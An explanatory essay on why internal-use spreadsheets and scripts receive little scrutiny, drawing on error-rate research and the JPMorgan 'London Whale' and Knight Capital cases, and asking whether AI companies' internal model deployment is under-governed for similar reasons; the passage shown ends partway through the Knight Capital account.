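# Why internal-use tools cause outsized losses, and whether internal AI deployment is under-governed for the same reasons

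## What is an internal-use tool, and why is it checked less than a product?

An internal-use tool is software, a spreadsheet, a script or a model that an organisation uses in its own work and does not supply to customers. A restaurant's staff rota is one, and so is a script that copies each night's sales into a shop's accounts. Microsoft sells Excel as a product, but the workbook an accountant builds in Excel to plan next year's budget is an internal-use tool. Another example is a risk model at the US bank JPMorgan Chase, which staff ran on spreadsheets, as the magazine CFO reported. The bank lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012, and errors in the model helped hide the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*.

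Many of these tools come from end-user computing, in which staff build their own tools outside the IT department's development process. *End-User Computing Applications* (Hill and Barnes, 2011) quotes a textbook that defines such a tool as an information system "developed by the users themselves rather than IT professionals". Most are spreadsheets, but Richard Mann, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, also counts databases, queries and scripts. He adds that their makers generally have no formal IT training and follow no coding standards. IT departments build internal-use tools too, so internal-use tools and end-user computing overlap but are not the same.

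An outsized loss is one that is very large compared with the tool's cost or the scrutiny it received, as when a workbook written in an afternoon misprices a contract worth millions. Third-party harm is harm to people who neither built the tool nor chose to use it, such as a student whose university calculates her degree result in a faulty spreadsheet. A release gate is a point at which a product must pass tests or approval before customers can use it. Regulators operate release gates for new drugs and medical devices, and a software company has one if its test team must approve an update before anyone can download it.

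### From a private calculation to a department's routine

Suppose an analyst at an investment company wants to know which shares in a portfolio earned least last quarter. She opens a blank workbook and types in figures and formulas, which is the most common way to start a spreadsheet. Baker, Powell and colleagues analysed 1,597 survey responses in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), mostly from business-school alumni and people on the mailing lists of two software firms. About 49% entered data and formulas directly, another 23% borrowed the design of an older spreadsheet, and 81% worked alone. The full figures, in the Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of SERP On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage*, show that 91% never used a systems development methodology, the sequence of specifying, designing and testing that professional programmers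 are supposed to follow.

A colleague asks for a copy, and the analyst emails the file. Only 11.5% of the survey's respondents kept their spreadsheets for personal use. Next quarter the analyst saves the workbook under a new name and replaces the figures. *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments* (2011), an automated analysis of 65,000 files, describes the same habit of repeating a task by making a new workbook or sheet for each period. Any mistake in the formulas goes into every copy. By the second year she has recorded a macro, a small program that replays her keystrokes, to bring in prices from the company's database, and her manager has begun to use the output to decide what to sell.

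Then she leaves, and a successor takes over a file he did not write. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010), in *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, interviewed 27 staff at Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, about such handovers. Spreadsheets there lasted more than five years on average, and 13 analysts used each one. About 85% of the interviewees often passed spreadsheets to colleagues, and 70% had trouble understanding the ones they received. Just over half of the tasks they described were calculations that someone would use to make a decision. Xia (2025) notes that two of the five most frequently reported spreadsheet errors still occur when people miss mistakes in inherited files or misread their results.

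Nothing in this history would prompt a review. The analyst saved a file, emailed it, renamed it and handed it over, and nobody decided at any of those steps that the department would depend on it. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), a study of spreadsheets in working use, found real cases of the same drift. Developers reported that a design had come from a predecessor file, or had grown during a project without anyone consciously designing it. Hermans and colleagues point out that large companies do periodically audit spreadsheets in key processes. But a workbook can become essential between audits.

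### Five conditions that keep scrutiny low

The analyst's workbook went unreviewed under five conditions common to internal-use tools. Such a tool has no release gate, its builder checks their own work, no complete list of such tools exists, few outsiders can see failures, and the tool has wide access to data and systems.

A company that sells software has to set a release date, and before that date testers, lawyers and in some industries regulators can hold the product back. The company has reason to listen to them, since it may have to compensate customers for a faulty product and may lose them to a competitor. An internal tool goes into service when its builder saves it, so other people have no set occasion to object beforehand. Hill and Barnes observe that users working in haste leave out the walk-through, testing, documentation and independent review. An organisation can add an approval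 step of its own. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a bank whose policy required department managers to consult the head of IT before approving a new tool. But this step depended on the goodwill of executives, and when the executives changed, the bank withdrew its support and suspended the whole control project.

With no gate, checking is left to the person who built the tool. Hill and Barnes note that the developer is often "simultaneously sponsor, programmer, tester, and user". Surveys differ widely on how much these people test. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (Thorne and Hancock, 2019) had 39 replies from two units of a British higher education institution, and 59% of those who answered the question never tested their spreadsheets. The figure was 17% in Baker and colleagues' much larger sample.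 The difference is probably due partly to who replied, since business-school alumni and users of specialist modelling software are likely to be more careful than registry staff. *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022) describes self-taught staff who neither planned nor tested their models, which is closer to Thorne and Hancock's result.

Even careful users seldom get a second opinion on their spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet testing in practice* (Roy, Hermans and van Deursen, 2017) surveyed 72 people, some of them recruited through the mailing list of a group concerned with spreadsheet risk. While 97% looked over their own spreadsheets for errors, 68% asked colleagues to review them, and only 6% of those always did so. One interviewee had never thought about testing tools because "a spreadsheet is spreadsheet, not an application". A product depends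 less on its maker to find faults, because thousands of customers try it on cases the maker never considered, and competitors and journalists have something to gain from finding a fault.

To correct this, a manager would first need to know which tools exist. Thorne and Hancock ran a script across their institution's shared drives and found 228,704 spreadsheets for about 1,000 staff, not counting files on personal hard disks. Many were surely no longer used, but the researchers could not tell how many. 86% of respondents did not know who was responsible for managing the risks. Chambers and Hamill instead asked every manager at their bank to list the critical tools in use. They still found highly critical tools that nobody had listed, because no one felt that they owned them. Staff used some of these so routinely that they had stopped thinking of them as applications. A list also goes out of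 date at once, because people create and retire spreadsheets daily. *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010) calls the inventory "a constantly moving target".

*End User Computing* (Panko and Port, 2013) compares end-user computing to dark matter, because there is an enormous amount of it and IT departments and management mostly can't see it. Chatbots may be its newest form. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey of more than 1,000 US employees in which 59% used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. In the survey's release, a technology company's head of product also advised buying approved tools, and such a company has an interest in the finding. A seller, by contrast, knows what it sells because it sends out invoices, and it can write to its customers, issue a correction or recall the product.

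Product failures also tend to come to light without any effort by the seller. A customer who gets a wrong answer complains, asks for money back or talks to a reporter, and a regulator may open an inquiry. When an internal tool fails, the few people who use it are the ones in a position to notice. In the survey by Baker and colleagues, only 18% of respondents made spreadsheets for more than five other people. Users can correct a wrong number without telling anyone, and they have little reason to report it. Some internal tools do feed documents that outsiders read. Mann gives the case of a staff-built tool that puts incorrect data into a bank's submission to its regulator, but even then the regulator receives only the figure and not the formula behind it. This condition rests more on reasoning than on measurement, because failures that nobody outside sees are hard for researchers to count.

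Someone who buys software decides what it may access, and a large buyer's security staff will want answers before they connect it to anything important. An internal tool usually runs with permissions its builder already holds, so nobody has to approve its access. Chambers and Hamill describe a spreadsheet that loaded reports from their bank's trading system and general ledger, compared them with a 400-line macro, and then needed heavy editing by hand. Hill and Barnes add that data become much less secure once a user copies them out of a company database, because the copy may end up on a laptop or flash drive. Wide access also increases the potential losses. Chambers and Hamill concluded that even simple spreadsheets could cause large losses at a bank where transactions above €1 billion were commonplace.

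### Why light checking often makes sense

Still, organisations do not need to inspect every spreadsheet. Most are small, and many do one calculation and are never opened again, as *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) observes. About half of the staff who responded to Thorne and Hancock said that their spreadsheets typically lasted a few months or less, compared with the five years at Robeco. These tools are also very useful. Staff build them because the official system cannot yet do what the job needs, and the organisation would lose that work if everyone had to wait for the IT department.

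Review is expensive. *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets* (McGeady and McGouran, 2009) describes how a division of an Irish bank listed and repaired its critical staff-built tools. The work began in 2006, and outside consultants stayed until December 2007. It took one full-time and two part-time employees, plus a project manager and six analysts from a consultancy, and each tool required eighteen pieces of information. All this covered only the critical tools, a category the bank deliberately kept small; daily use alone did not make a tool critical. *Leveraging User Profile and Behaviour to Design Practical Spreadsheet Controls* (Wu, 2011) suggests that many companies never start because controls look intrusive to the people who have to follow them and the benefits are hard to quantify, especially for a company that has not yet had a serious incident.

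A review is worth doing when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that a tool contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that the review would catch it, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs £100 of somebody's time, one tool in ten has a serious error, and reviewers catch half of these errors. The review is then worth doing only if an error would cost more than £2,000. An error in the seating plan for an office party would cost much less than that, while one in a spreadsheet that values a bond portfolio would cost far more.

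People do seem to reason roughly like this. Baker and colleagues found that among respondents who built large spreadsheets critical to their jobs, 54% always tested their work and 2% never did. Among those who built smaller, less important spreadsheets, 8% always did and 41% never did. The first group was also more expert, so importance may not explain the whole difference. Some organisations apply the principle deliberately. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016) presents a program that scores spreadsheets by importance, use and complexity so that auditors can concentrate on the riskiest. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from US banking regulators, also takes a "risk-based approach".

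The argument for light checking is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depends on somebody revising the estimate of *L* as the tool spreads. In the analyst's case, *L* was close to zero on the first afternoon, when the decision not to check was made, and very large three years later. Second, the organisation estimates *L* itself. If it counts only its own losses, it may check less than third parties exposed to harm would want.

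### The same question for AI companies

AI companies, here meaning those that develop frontier models (AI models among the most capable at the time), have a very different kind of internal-use tool. Internal deployment means that a company uses an AI model it developed for its own work, such as writing code, whether or not customers can use the model too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, which said in early 2025 that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

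A frontier model is neither cheap nor simple, so the case for not checking a small spreadsheet does not automatically extend to it, but the five conditions might. The central question is whether those conditions hold inside AI companies, and whether the companies' use of their own best models therefore goes unchecked for the same reasons as the analyst's workbook.

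## How often are spreadsheets and scripts wrong?

The £100 review example assumed that one tool in ten has a serious error and that a reviewer catches half of these errors. Researchers have tried to measure both rates since the 1980s, almost always in spreadsheets. They have a fairly good idea of how often people get formulas wrong and how often reviewers notice, but they know much less about how often the mistakes matter.

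### What auditors find in working spreadsheets

The best-known figure comes from *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), which pooled six sets of inspections covering 85 spreadsheets that organisations were already using. Inspectors found errors in 94% of the files. Commercial auditors did most of the work, typically over several days per file. An error might be a total that leaves out a row or a formula that points to the wrong cell.

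Earlier audits found errors in a much smaller share of spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) compiles seven field audits of 367 spreadsheets. Only 24% of the files had errors overall, but the most recent audits found errors in at least 86% of theirs. Later auditors probably looked harder. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an early study in which one auditor spent about two hours on each workbook and found errors in five of 20. Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. UK tax officials reported errors in 10.7% of 273 small-business returns, but that figure covers only mistakes that meant more tax was due.

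Powell and colleagues doubt the 94% figure. They examined an earlier version of Panko's pool, which had seven sources and gave an average error rate of 5.2% of cells. Three of the sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no definition of an error. The largest source, which covered 30 project-finance models, counted every formula that an auditor queried with the developer as an error. The models were first drafts, which the developers later revised six times on average. Panko's 2016 table drops the cell error rate from those drafts but still counts all 30 models as faulty. Leaving them out lowers the share of faulty spreadsheets only to about 91%, so the broad finding still holds. But it may not apply to ordinary spreadsheets, since the 30 models averaged 2,182 different formulas each and a company is unlikely to pay an outside firm to spend days on a small workbook.

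The number is also old. Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, reviewed 122 papers published up to June 2022 and repeated the figure that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. They cited papers from 2007 and 2009 for it rather than a new audit.

A different approach is to scan a whole company's files by machine. Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in 2001, and its emails became public during the legal investigation. Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, extracted 15,770 readable spreadsheets from the attachments, of which 9,120 contained formulas. In 24% of the files with formulas, they found at least one of the error codes that Excel displays when a calculation fails, such as #DIV/0! for a division by zero. This is a poor estimate of how many files were wrong, because a cell can show #DIV/0! harmlessly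 when next month's data hasn't been entered yet, and a formula that adds up the wrong column shows an ordinary number. As Hermans and Murphy-Hill point out, an automated scan can't determine what a formula was intended to do.

Schmitz and Jannach (2016), in *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, partly avoided this problem by comparing successive versions of the same file to find formulas that somebody had corrected. They inspected about 200 files and a few dozen email conversations, and found 28 errors that they were confident had produced wrong numbers. In one file, a formula multiplied 1,500 by cell D4 instead of D10, which made the result too low. In another, a column of calculations left out the price of gas. Fourteen of the errors were mechanical slips, nine were mistakes of logic and five were omissions. The method finds only errors that someone at Enron had already noticed,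 so it can't give an error rate.

### Why a small error rate spoils a large workbook

People make errors in a small percentage of spreadsheet cells. Across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone to build spreadsheets from written problems, Panko found that an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. His table also includes a few intensive inspections of working spreadsheets that counted cells, where the error rate was between 1.2% and 2.5%. In an earlier audit of 50 working spreadsheets, Powell, Baker and Lawson found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. The laboratory figure is the least useful guide to office work, because the tasks were small and nobody went on to use the results.

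A rate of 1% sounds harmless until one counts the formulas. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a single formula is wrong, and suppose that a workbook has *n* formulas whose errors are independent of one another. Each formula is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and 100 formulas, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one error. With 500 formulas, the chance of an error is over 99%. Someone ten times as careful, with *p* = 0.1%, would still have a 39% chance of an error in 500 formulas.

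But formulas in a real workbook are not independent, mainly because people copy them. If someone writes a formula once and drags it down 1,000 rows, the 1,000 cells will usually be all right or all wrong together. Treating them as independent would make at least one error almost certain at *p* = 1%, when the true chance is close to 1%. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) therefore counts each unique formula once, regardless of how many copies it has, and obtains error probabilities of 78% to 97% for most of its example spreadsheets. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found that Enron workbooks containing formulas had an average of 2,223 each, but only 100 unique ones. Counting unique formulas is still an approximation, since people also make mistakes while copying, such as letting a reference shift when it should stay fixed.

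Errors also cluster by author and by file. A builder who misunderstands a tax rule may make the same mistake in every cell that applies it, and some people are more careful than others. Powell and colleagues cite an audit of three large workbooks from one company, in which 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7% of cells were faulty. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more workbooks free of errors than the formula predicts, and the rest contain more errors.

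### What a reviewer catches

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, in which people searching a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. The assumption that a review catches half the errors is therefore about right for a single reviewer, but some errors are much harder to find than others. In one of the studies, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them found the easiest error, fewer than 40% found any given error in the harder half, and nobody found all 14.

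More reviewers help, but less than one might expect. In an experiment by Panko, individuals caught 63% of the errors and teams of three caught 83%. If each person's misses were independent, all three would miss an error only about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and the team would catch about 95%. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for everybody, though teams still did far better than individuals on the most difficult ones.

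Thorough inspection is slow. Software companies that inspect code line by line have found that reviewers should cover only about 100 lines an hour and stop after about an hour, because they miss more errors when they rush or tire. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 22 hours to inspect a project-finance model with 2,182 different formulas. Powell, Baker and Lawson's team averaged 3.25 hours on each of the 50 spreadsheets in their earlier audit. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests they may therefore have missed errors, which would make their estimated error rate of 0.8% to 1.8% too low. Auditing software is quicker, but in one test the programs caught only 27% of the errors a researcher had planted.

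The person who built a spreadsheet usually decides whether it needs a review, and builders greatly underestimate their chance of having made an error. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 business students to build a two-year income forecast, either alone or in groups of three, and then to estimate the chance that they had made an error. Those working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. The groups estimated 13%, but 27% of them had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought their own forecast was correct, well over half did.

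These were students working for extra credit, but experience does not seem to prevent errors. In a 1987 experiment that Panko cites, nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. All nine made an error in at least one, and on average they described themselves as "quite confident". Panko's explanation is that people learn to judge their own accuracy only when somebody regularly shows them their mistakes. Programmers get this feedback from testing. Someone who never tests a spreadsheet finishes sooner and usually hears no complaint, so not testing feels justified.

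### How many of the errors matter?

A formula can be wrong for years without doing any harm. Poon and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who earns 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% below that. If the builder types "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the spreadsheet calculates a commission of $45 rather than $75 on sales of exactly $1,500, but is correct for every other amount. An auditor would count this formula as an error, though it may never cause a wrong payment.

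The best evidence on how many spreadsheet errors affect results comes from Powell, Baker and Lawson's *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They audited 25 working spreadsheets from two consultancies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers independently checked each workbook, combined their lists of suspicious formulas and reviewed every one with the workbook's developer. They then corrected each confirmed error and recorded how much the correction changed the most important result that depended on it.

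In 25 workbooks, auditors raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Audits that count unconfirmed suspicions, such as the one of the 30 project-finance models, may therefore overstate the problem considerably. Nine of the workbooks had no confirmed errors, while two had 66 of the 117. Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell and the right one happened to hold the same value. Such an error can still produce a wrong answer if either value later changes.

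The other 70 errors, or 60%, did change a result, and were spread over 11 workbooks. Of the 66 changes that the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 were below 10% and four were above 100%. The largest dollar changes were about $110.5 million in one workbook and $74 million in another. These sums are changes in the value of a cell and can't be read as losses, because the researchers did not trace whether anyone acted on the wrong figures.

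Powell, Baker and Lawson concluded that "devastating errors are rare", but offered this only as a hypothesis. Their sample of 25 workbooks can't support a stronger claim, and it probably makes spreadsheets look more reliable than they generally are. The developers were volunteers, and each was asked for a workbook they had built within the past year and understood well. A file that has passed through several owners, like the one the analyst's successor took over, would probably be less reliable. The developers also had a say in what counted as an error, and some of them already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was close enough.

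Other estimates of the share of spreadsheets with serious errors vary widely. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and the US law on company accounts, reports that two professional auditors each estimated in interviews that about 5% had "show stopper" errors. It also notes that the accounting firm KPMG, which found errors in 91% of 22 spreadsheets, counted only those that would make a difference to decision makers. The auditors were probably thinking of errors that would wreck a project, and KPMG of anything a manager would want to know. One tool in ten is a defensible guess for the share with project-wrecking errors, but it is much too low if the count includes every error that would matter to a manager.

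Powell, Baker and Lawson saw no sign in the files they audited that spreadsheets had fewer serious errors when more was at stake, although people with large, important spreadsheets said in a survey by Baker and colleagues that they tested more. A rota for the doctors and nurses of a medical practice was nearly perfect, though a mistake would at worst have given someone an awkward shift. The workbooks that a large financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were very complex and full of errors. This was an impression, not a measurement, but it has a plausible cause, since important calculations also tend to be large and complicated.

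### Scripts, released software and tools written with AI

The evidence for scripts is less direct. Panko lists four large collections of inspections from industry, including Cisco and AT&T, in which between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code contained an error. That is close to the rate for spreadsheet cells, and Panko argues that people make mistakes at about the same rate in any tasks of similar difficulty, such as writing formulas and code. But professional programmers wrote the code that was inspected. An analyst or scientist who writes a script alone may make more errors, and usually has no colleague to inspect it.

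The comparison with professional software still suggests that spreadsheets differ from products mostly in how much they are checked after they are written. According to Panko, software developers remove roughly 90% of a program's errors before delivery, which would leave about two to four per thousand lines. Inspections of finished spreadsheets find several times as many per thousand cells. Software developers put much of their effort into testing, which took 27% to 34% of all development resources in 84 projects and 40% to 60% of working time for teams at Microsoft.

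This partly supports the idea that internal-use tools are more error-prone than products, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Lines of code and spreadsheet cells are different units, and commercial programs and spreadsheets serve different purposes and are written by people with different training. A fair test would use the same method to count errors in internal tools and commercial products that do the same job. None of the audits described here did this. They also leave out internal software that IT departments build and test, which may be much closer to a product.

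These error rates also don't apply to spreadsheets and scripts that people make with AI. They measure the mistakes of people typing formulas and code, and Poon and colleagues' search for papers ended five months before the release of ChatGPT. An AI model may make fewer mistakes than a person, or different ones. The detection rates are more relevant when a person checks the work. Someone who would miss 40% of the errors in a colleague's workbook may not do better with a chatbot's, and can't ask a colleague what each formula was meant to do. AI also speeds up making a tool with hundreds of formulas, but a person still needs hours to read them.

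## How does an error in an internal tool become a large loss?

Powell, Baker and Lawson measured how much errors changed a spreadsheet's results, but not what the errors cost. Official inquiries into JPMorgan Chase, the broker Knight Capital and the fund manager AXA Rosenberg traced errors in code and formulas through people's decisions to the resulting financial losses.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

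JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A few of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The simplest kind works like insurance, with the buyer paying a regular premium and the seller paying out if a named company defaults. The London traders mostly dealt in contracts on indices of many companies, and they held so many contracts that the press nicknamed one trader, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale".

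JPMorgan limited the traders' risk partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of staying within over a set period. It used a probability of 95% and a period of one day. A common way to calculate VaR is to take the price changes on each of the last 100 trading days, work out what each day's changes would do to today's portfolio, and rank the results. If the portfolio would have lost more than $90 million on five of those days, VaR is $90 million. The bank should then expect to lose more than $90 million on about one day in 20. VaR does not measure how much more, and one day is a short period for a position that would take months to sell.

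In mid-January 2012, VaR for the whole bank exceeded its $125 million limit, in large part because of the credit portfolio. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. Meanwhile, the Chief Investment Office pressed for approval of a new VaR model, which its staff expected to give a lower number. They thought the old model exaggerated the risk, and new capital rules gave them another reason to replace it.

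The office had assigned the model to a London mathematician. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) cites the bank's own task force, which found that he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. *Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?* (Hern, 2013) quotes the task force's description of the model, which ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and required staff to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand.

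JPMorgan had this model reviewed by its Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders and had to approve models before the bank relied on them. US guidance on bank models already called for independent checks of this kind. The reviewers noticed the copying and pasting and recorded that it was prone to error. They approved the model at the end of January anyway, on the understanding that the Chief Investment Office would automate the calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no good grounds for thinking that the office could do so in time, and nobody checked whether it had. They also asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the Chief Investment Office had hurried the review.

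In a single day, the new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, well within its limit. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives similar figures for the first quarter of 2012. The bank reported $67 million under the new method, then restated it as $129 million under the old one after the losses became public.

### From $51 billion to $157 billion

The credit portfolio's net notional value, which is the amount of debt its contracts insured, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The traders could not have lost the whole sum, but a portfolio three times as large generally loses more when prices move the wrong way. The growth began as an attempt to make the portfolio less risky. Managers had told the traders to reduce the capital that the bank had to hold against it. Selling the existing contracts would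 have meant taking losses, so the traders bought new contracts that they hoped would offset the existing ones.

Besides VaR, the bank watched the comprehensive risk measure, which estimated, at a 99.9% confidence level, how much the portfolio could lose over a year in extremely bad conditions. It rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion by the beginning of March. The Chief Investment Office's head of market risk wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". He and his colleagues disputed the calculation instead of asking why the result had tripled. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and advisories between January and the end of April.

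Losses were small at first. The portfolio lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, and on 23 March the head of the office told the traders to stop trading. By then they held too much to sell quickly. Newspapers reported on the trades in early April, and Dimon told investors the coverage was a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank announced a loss of about $2 billion. The total for the year came to at least $6.2 billion, though Hern's article puts it at up to $9 billion.

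The final loss was close to the $6.3 billion that the risk managers had dismissed. This was partly luck, because the measure estimated a loss that the bank should exceed only one year in a thousand, rather than forecasting the actual loss. But even if the risk managers doubted the exact number, its threefold rise in two months was reason enough to look at what the traders had bought.

### Dividing by the sum

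The best-known error in the new model was in one formula. To estimate VaR, the model needed to know how much certain rates moved from one day to the next. One of these was the hazard rate, which is roughly the yearly chance that a company will default, as implied by the price of insuring its debt. If *a* is the old rate and *b* the new one, the modeller intended to divide the change by the average of the two:

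(*b* − *a*) / ((*a* + *b*) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided by their sum:

(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the rate moves from 2% to 3%, a difference of one percentage point. The average of the two rates is 2.5%, so the change should be 1 / 2.5, or 40%. The spreadsheet would divide by their sum, 5%, and give 1 / 5, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula always gives half the intended answer.

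Halving every change makes a portfolio look about half as risky. If a position loses $1 million for every 1% rise in the rate, and the rate rises by more than 6% on five days in 100, VaR should be $6 million. The faulty formula would halve those rises, so VaR would be $3 million. Excel would show no error code, and someone reading the sheet would have no reason to doubt a change of 20% that should have been 40%.

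JPMorgan Chase's task force confirmed this error in an appendix to its report, which the bank released with its *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors. The task force found that the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided by their sum instead of their average. Campbell (2016) repeats the finding in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* and concludes that the error led to "a significant understatement of the trading risk". The task force, however, thought that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but could not work out by how much. It also could not establish when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every contract.

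This formula probably doesn't explain the whole fall in VaR, although both involve a factor of two. Staff expected the new method to reduce VaR substantially even when it worked as intended. The model also had other faults that lowered VaR. Many of the contracts seldom traded, so staff entered the same price for several days in a row, and the model treated the unchanged prices as a lack of risk. GlobalCapital reports that the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2011 was $60 million under both methods. If the formula alone had halved VaR, one might expect the new method to have halved the 2011 figure too, although the error may not have been in that calculation.

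The bank found the formula error indirectly. In early May, with losses mounting, a senior risk manager asked a reviewer to look again at the software behind the model. The reviewer found a different error, which had little effect on VaR but led to a closer look at everything else. The bank decided to go back to the old model, and people noticed the division by the sum only after that decision.

### Did the spreadsheet cause the loss?

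Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports that the bank laid "a portion of the blame" on a spreadsheet error, and that portion was modest. The passage on the manual spreadsheets comes on page 127 of a 129-page report, according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Hern's headline, which suggests that Excel might be the most dangerous software in the world, fits the evidence less well.

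The bank lost money because its traders held huge positions, prices moved against them, and they could not get out without moving prices further. A correct formula would not have made those contracts worth more. People in the industry disagreed from the start about how far to blame the risk figures. When the bank announced the first $2 billion of losses, *Risk* magazine's *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate* reported that some experts saw VaR as an "innocent bystander" and others as a "willing accomplice".

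The argument that the error survived because it gave an answer people wanted rests on timing. The Chief Investment Office was over its risk limit in January, wanted a model that would bring it back under, and got one within weeks. Senate investigators saw a motive in this. They concluded that the new model's lower figure let the office end its breach and take on much more risk, and they treated the model as part of a wider pattern of disputing or adjusting risk measures that constrained the traders. This explanation could be true even if nobody planted the faulty formula, because a team that hopes for a lower number is more likely to look for mistakes that make the number too high than for ones that make it too low.

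JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, instead stresses poor judgement and execution, and says that scrutiny failed to keep up as the office's activities became more complex. Each account has its bias, since the bank's managers were investigating their own bank and the Senate staff were preparing a hearing on the abuse of derivatives. The notice announcing the managers' report warned that regulators might see the facts differently.

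A correct VaR might not have stopped the traders. It would have kept the office over its limit in February, and somebody senior would have had to cut the positions or raise the limit again, as Dimon had already done once. The office went over its other limits hundreds of times without stopping, and it dismissed a much more alarming number. But VaR was the figure that the bank published and that senior managers knew best. A reading of $130 million or more in February, on a portfolio that was still growing, would have been harder to explain away than a technical measure few of them followed. The spreadsheet hid the danger more than it created it, and may have given the traders a few more weeks to enlarge the positions.

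Other spreadsheets helped hide the losses. The traders had to price their contracts every day, and as the losses grew they chose prices that made the portfolio look better. A control team was supposed to test these prices against independent ones but, as with the VaR model, the check relied on a poorly checked tool. The task force found that the team used spreadsheets that no manager had vetted and that staff had to update by hand. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted the traders' prices.

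The bank itself was never in danger. It earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012, and the board halved Dimon's pay to $11.5 million.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was much smaller, and its error nearly put it out of business. Knight was a US broker that executed share orders, including many from ordinary investors. On 1 August 2012, its computers sent millions of unintended orders, and it lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed that morning's events (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

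The error was in Knight's order router, a program that received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the market. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send out ten orders for 100 shares each, count the shares as it bought them, and stop when the total reached 1,000. Without that count, it could not detect that the order was complete.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that kept count elsewhere in the router. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but no one retested it, since no one was using it. The defect did no harm for seven years.

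In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would now send an order to the new programme on a server with the new code, but it would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Knight ran the router on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, no other technician checked the work, and nobody realised that the code was missing. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

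Knight still had time to catch the mistake. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff. Each one mentioned the router and contained the error message "Power Peg disabled". The staff did not act on them, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and people did not usually read them when they arrived.

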